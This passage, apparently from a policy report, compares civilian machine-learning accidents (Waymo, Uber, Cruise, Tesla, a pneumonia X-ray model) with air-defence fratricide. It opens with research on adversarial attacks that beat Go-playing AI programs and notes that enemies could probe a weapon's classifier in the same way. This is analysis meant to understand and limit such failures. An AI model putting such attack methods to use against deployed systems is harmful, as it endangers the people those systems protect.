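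Some attackers needed little computing power. The one that won 81 percent of its games took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. But the defences did help. That attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 steps before each move instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single, unchanging attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

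The attackers could test the defending Go program on as many positions as they liked. An enemy could do that to a weapon's classifier only with a copy of it, perhaps from a captured drone. Rules have a similar weakness, since an enemy who can no longer fly below one threshold may look for another. The repairs to the Go programs generalised strikingly little. A beginner can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, whatever the ring's shape. The retrained networks handled the rings they had been trained on but failed on others that looked much the same to a human player. Other training methods may do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest several.

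### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has made a repair whose dates and aftermath are largely public. Its cars use machine learning. In the autumn of 2025, some of them drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off, which Texas, like other states, forbids.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. According to the notice, the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

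The old feature caused this behaviour only after another part of the software changed. This was in effect a negative flip in a whole vehicle rather than in a single classifier. The notice does not state which parts were learned.

The repair took eight weeks from the first known case:

- On September 22 a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then passed it.
- In October engineers noticed that such cases were increasing and found the cause.
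- On October 30 a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule.
- Between November 5 and 17 Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars.

The new software no longer put getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it. This looks like a hand-written priority rule, though the notice gives no technical details. Waymo delivered the update quickly because it owns the cars and can update them itself. In 1991, the corrected Patriot software took about as long, ten days, to reach a single base at Dhahran.

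The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more school bus violations in November after Waymo said it had changed the software. Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company on November 24 whether it would comply and noted that the district had documented 19 incidents. By early January the district's count was about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case on March 25.

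One of the later cases had a different cause, a wrong answer from a human assistant. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

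In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after November 17, 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). By early December neither agency appeared to have published a conclusion about the cause.

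Waymo may well have corrected the fault it found, even though most of the incidents came after the repair. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since then has been much longer, so the rate of incidents may have fallen. Regulators have not published the figures needed to calculate it. The January case also suggests that some later violations had nothing to do with the original fault, so the cars could still pass a school bus for other reasons.

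### Rule repairs that took years

Exercises had exposed Patriot's trouble with IFF before 2003, but the Army had not fixed it, which suggests that hand-written software is not easy to correct. *Machine Failing* blames the waterfall method, in which feedback from users comes late. Raytheon followed this method after winning a contract in 1985 to modernise the software. Before then, government auditors had found that the Army kept producing Patriot even though tests had identified major problems. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army review concluded that mistaken ideas at the start of the project had proved "difficult and expensive to correct" later.

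None of these obstacles involved reading or editing code. But the IFF fault may not have been just one bad line, because identification also depends on radios, codes and transponders. No public account describes what a full repair would have required.

After USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist. The same article values another F/A-18F lost on the deployment at $60 million. It does not say how much of the $55 million went to software and how much to equipment, testing or installation. Other ships had the same IFF fault, so the money probably paid for work on more than one. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a single software correction costs, but it doesn't suggest that correcting an established combat system is cheap.

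Conventional software can also be quick to repair. During the 2021 Kabul evacuation, Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, fixed its failing planning tool in 12 hours. Its engineers tested each change in a separate copy of the system before releasing it, while liaison officers, some on the ground, told them what users needed.

Lockheed Martin won the contract for Kessel Run's predecessor, an earlier modernisation programme, in 2006. A decade after the requirements were settled, that programme still involved users very little. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run during the evacuation, said the 12-hour repair would have been impossible if users had first encountered the software in one "big bang" release.

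A planning tool is easier to correct than a weapon in some ways. Users notice at once when a page won't load, whereas a weapon's crew may not find out for months that a label was wrong. A planning tool's errors are also likely to do less harm. *Machine Failing*, by Jeffrey Ding, gives the example of an aircraft that takes off without a tanker to refuel it and has to land somewhere that won't accept its passengers. Ding doubts that such rapid releases would suit nuclear command and control.

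Even so, repair times vary so widely that the kind of software is probably not what matters most. Engineers corrected a conventional planning tool in hours, but Patriot's IFF trouble persisted through years of exercises. Waymo needed eight weeks, and Maven's contractors retrained its models on new pictures of Ukraine within a few months. In each of the faster cases, someone with the authority to change the system was watching it in use. Machine learning adds most to testing, because developers who retrain a model in a hurry have to check everything it does, not just what they meant to change.

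### Limits around the model

Engineers can sometimes avoid or delay retraining by putting a hand-written limit around the learned part. Waymo did something like this in November 2026, when it recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported 11 entries into closed lanes and said Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways because it had no final correction yet. The company had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for driving past closed ramps into construction zones, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

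A limit that can only block an action has a property that retraining lacks. Let F be the set of tracks a weapon would fire on, and let L be the set that the limit allows. With the limit in place, the weapon fires only on tracks in both:

F ∩ L

Everything in this set was already in F, so the limit cannot cause a wrongful shot at a track the weapon would not have fired at before. The limit also still holds after retraining, because the weapon cannot fire outside L however an update changes F.

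The limit may also block shots the weapon ought to take. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* proposes a related design for AI systems that answer questions about images. The design leaves the original model unchanged and adds a component that can only withhold an answer. The researchers set the threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would withhold. An air-defence unit could do the same by counting how many real missiles a proposed limit would have stopped it from intercepting in past engagements and simulations.

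How well a limit works depends on what the car must detect to follow it. "Stay off freeways" needs only a map and the car's position, but "Stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights" fails whenever the software doesn't recognise the bus or its lights. The car in Austin on January 12 relied on a person to decide whether it was facing such a bus, and the person got it wrong.

A rule that stops a weapon from firing automatically at friendly aircraft would add little, because recognising them is the difficult part. A rule against automatic fire at anything inside a marked corridor would protect aircraft there even if the classifier mistook them all for missiles, as long as the radar located them correctly. An enemy who learned of the corridor could send missiles along it, so a crew would still need to be able to fire there by hand. Planners would also have to mark the corridor, which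 they had not done near Karbala when a Patriot missile killed Nathan White.

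## Whether civilian machine-learning accidents are the closer comparison

The software in Waymo's robotaxis is more like the software in a machine-learning weapon than Patriot's ever was. Driverless cars and machine-learning weapons both use models fitted to data to recognise objects in cluttered places. Both often depend on a person to catch mistakes, and that person may have little time or be looking elsewhere. Civilian accidents also leave better public records. If these similarities are the ones that matter, car crashes are a better guide than the Vincennes disaster to how machine-learning weapons will fail.

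### Cummings on self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, who expects learned weapons to have hidden faults, was once senior safety adviser at NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator. She drew five lessons from that job, which she set out in 2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*:

- Automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software.
- The ways AI fails are hard to predict.
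- A model's estimate of probability is no substitute for judgement when information is missing.
- Models need constant maintenance because the world changes.
- Automated vehicles can disrupt the larger system around them. Twenty cars belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company, once lost their connection to its operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam.

Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, a slide presentation, offers the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker", which would include weapons.

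One of her examples closely resembles Patriot's failure at Dhahran. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected correct readings from lidar, a laser sensor. Patriot's misplaced range gate likewise excluded a real Scud. The calculations were very different, but both systems discarded correct sensor data because it did not match a prediction.

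Her first lesson also limits what the comparison can show about machine learning. People write much of the software in a driverless car by hand, so a crash may have nothing to do with the learned parts.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own recordings:

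| Seconds before impact | The software's label | Where it expected the object to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
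| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That would have mattered less if it had remembered where she had been, since two positions are enough to work out how an object is moving:

velocity = (latest position − earlier position) / time between them

But whenever the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. With only one position, it assumed she was standing still. If a label lasted long enough, it assumed she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, when she was actually walking across it.

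The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking because they worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal that the delay had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. After it, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

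The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributor. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator.

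### Which faults were learned

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical account of the Tempe car, does not identify its learned components. Its descriptions still allow a reasonable guess:

| Fault | Probable source |
|---|---|
| The label kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Learned classifier |
| A new label wiped out the object's earlier positions | Hand-written rule |
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Hand-written rule |
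| Hard braking had to wait one second | Hand-written rule |
| The car would not brake hard merely to soften a crash | Hand-written rule |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Engineers' decision, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere |

If this division is right, the Tempe crash is a poor example of machine learning failing by itself. The classifier kept changing its answer, and its output went to rules written for stable answers. Project Maven's early labels also changed from one video frame to the next, but that only annoyed the analysts. The Uber car's software discarded the evidence of where the woman was going each time her label changed.

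The lost positions probably mattered more than the one-second delay, though the delay gets most of the attention. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 miles an hour. Braking at Uber's permitted maximum would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 miles an hour if it had taken effect instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. To stop in time within Uber's limits, the software needed to detect sooner that she was crossing.

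Uber later removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast, kept Volvo's emergency brakes on, and made the software remember an object's positions after its label changed. It then ran the sensor recordings from the crash through the revised software, and told NTSB that this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The revised software also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change produced this result. The correct labelling of the pedestrian suggests that the classifier had also improved.

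Uber had replaced Volvo's standard automatic braking, which might have saved the woman, with software that was in some respects worse at the same job. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations on her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

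### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed against the signal, passed in front of a Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about six metres.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned. While the woman was still crossing in front of the robotaxi, it sped up by about eight miles an hour because a learned model predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. The software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, although the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. When she landed in the robotaxi's lane, it could have avoided her by braking immediately, but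 it barely slowed before hitting her at 18.6 miles an hour.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after such an impact, and it began doing so a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

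Koopman found in a timeline by the engineering firm Exponent that the Cruise robotaxi's software stopped tracking the woman two seconds before the car hit her and recognised her only intermittently after that. Exponent, which Cruise hired, therefore gave too favourable an impression when it concluded that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked her, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

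Exponent also found no hardware or software failure. Koopman replies that software can work as designed and still not be good enough for the situation. That is also the best explanation of how Aegis could have "performed as designed" on Vincennes. The public material does not show whether the collision detector used machine learning. The decision to pull over without waiting for a person looks like a design choice, and a simple rule could have kept the car still until somebody checked underneath it.

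### Tesla's driver-assistance systems

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which people initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of these because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was otherwise unrelated, or the evidence was inconclusive.

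The most revealing group consists of 211 crashes in which a Tesla drove into something in front of it, killing 14 people. For 109 of these, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to react, the minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants for decisions to use lethal force. In the 135 crashes with suitable data, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

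The table includes only crashes, not cases where drivers looked up and braked in time, so it cannot show how often five seconds is enough. It does show that time is of little use to someone who isn't watching. Patriot crews were looking at their screens when the Tornado appeared, but they had difficulty knowing whether to believe what they saw.

A newer investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver's supervision. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added separate software to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which this software appears to have failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update might have affected three of the nine.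 NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

This failure closely resembles the one in the Air Force missile test, in which a recognition program did badly on unfamiliar data but still reported high confidence. A driver or a weapons crew can take over from software that has reached its limits only if something alerts them. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) said that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA also asked Tesla what it means by "regressions", a measure that appears often in Tesla's internal documents and may refer to something like negative flips. NHTSA did not appear to have announced an outcome by early December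 2026.

### X-rays from two hospitals

In a well-known medical case, a model got good test results by using the wrong evidence. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that they had trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Roughly a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in 100 from the other. The model could identify the source hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. It did worse on X-rays from a third institution.

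A program can score well on a pneumonia test just by identifying which hospital each X-ray came from. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays from each hospital, 330 with pneumonia from the first and 10 from the second. A program that looks only at the hospital gives every X-ray from the first the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low one. It ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one 78 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Among patients from the same hospital, it does no better than chance.

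Military data could easily contain the same flaw. If most training pictures of enemy vehicles come from satellites and most pictures of friendly ones come from drones, a model can get a high score by recognising the source of the picture instead of the vehicle. Ordinary testing would not reveal this if the test pictures came from the same sources.

Patriot's criteria in 2003 also relied on a clue that only tends to accompany a missile, the lack of an IFF reply, but engineers could find that clue by reading the criteria. Zech and colleagues needed data from different hospitals to find the clue their model relied on, and an armed force may have no comparable second source of data on an enemy's equipment.

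### Three kinds of system compared

Cars provide most of the civilian evidence, so they represent civilian systems here:

| | Civilian cars | Old air defence | Learned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Learned recognition combined with hand-written rules | Hand-written rules | Usually a similar mixture to cars |
| Setting | Crowded but familiar roads with traffic laws | Sky, sea or space, with few kinds of object | Anything from open sea to a city, perhaps one the model has never encountered |
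| Adversary | Rarely any | Enemies using decoys, chaff and jamming | The same, plus inputs designed to fool the model |
| Real-world data | Vast amounts from daily driving | Many tracks but few engagements | Often little on enemy equipment |
| Time to intervene | Often under 10 seconds | Seconds to several minutes | Similar in air defence; possibly none after a drone loses contact |
| Safe default | Usually to brake, then stay still | To hold fire, unless the missile is real | To hold fire in an attack; none when a real missile is coming |
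| Accident records | Often detailed and public, but dependent on companies | Detailed for a few cases, missing or secret for others | Mostly secret |

Self-driving car accidents are the closer comparison for the software, but older air-defence failures are closer for the adversary and the decision to shoot. Because cars and weapons differ in how much data they gather, car accidents could understate or overstate the risk from machine-learning weapons. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, yet Uber had not prepared its software for this. An armed force with far fewer chances to practise could overlook even more. But car accidents could also overstate the risk, because software on a public road must handle an enormous variety of ordinary events, while a weapon guarding an empty stretch of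 sea may face only a few.

Civilian accidents are better documented, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's report on how the company dealt with officials after the San Francisco accident. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The law firm worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the officials.

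Tesla's records have gaps too. The automatic crash reports it receives come mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Limits in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes in NHTSA's FSD investigation. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal records with so much blacked out.

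Still, investigators can sometimes settle the cause of a car crash quickly. About a month after a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, they reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests the self-driving software was not to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). By contrast, nine months after the F-15E shootdowns over Kuwait, the US military had apparently still published no finding on the cause.

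### Braking is not the same as holding fire

A car and a weapon should respond differently to the same uncertainty. Let p be the probability that a hazard or target is real, M the harm from failing to act if it is real, and W the harm from acting if it is not. Acting does less expected harm when:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M)

With invented values for the harms, the thresholds come out very far apart:

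| Decision | W | M | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for a possible pedestrian | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A drone attacks a possible enemy truck | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| A battery fires at a possible missile | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A self-driving car should brake even when its model gives a fairly low probability that somebody is in the road, so the dangerous errors are probabilities that are wrongly close to zero. For a drone, which should attack only when the identification of its target is nearly certain, the dangerous errors are probabilities wrongly close to one. A model might be reliable at one end of the scale and poor at the other, so a good safety record on the road would not show that its high probabilities can be trusted.

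A built-in delay can also make a missile launcher safer but a car more dangerous. After the Tornado shootdown, the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby gave people time to reconsider before firing. In Tempe, the car kept moving towards the woman while the system left time for a person to react. Even stopping is not always enough for a car, since the one in the Cruise accident stopped and then moved again.

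Failing to recognise a pedestrian is most like failing to notice a civilian near a legitimate target or failing to intercept a real missile. It is much less like firing at a friendly aircraft. The closest road counterpart to that is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that is not there. In 2023 Cummings called its cause a mystery and said NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from Tesla owners. Reuters reported that the agency closed its investigation of 695,000 Teslas in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (*U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

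That may be a sensible judgement about cars, since most needless braking hurts nobody. But when a weapon reacts to a target that isn't there, as a Patriot did in 2003, it can kill someone. The best-documented civilian accidents therefore mostly involve the wrong kind of error for predicting fratricide. They are more useful for predicting when machine-learning weapons will overlook civilians, when supervisors will stop watching, and when hand-written rules will make a classifier's mistakes worse.
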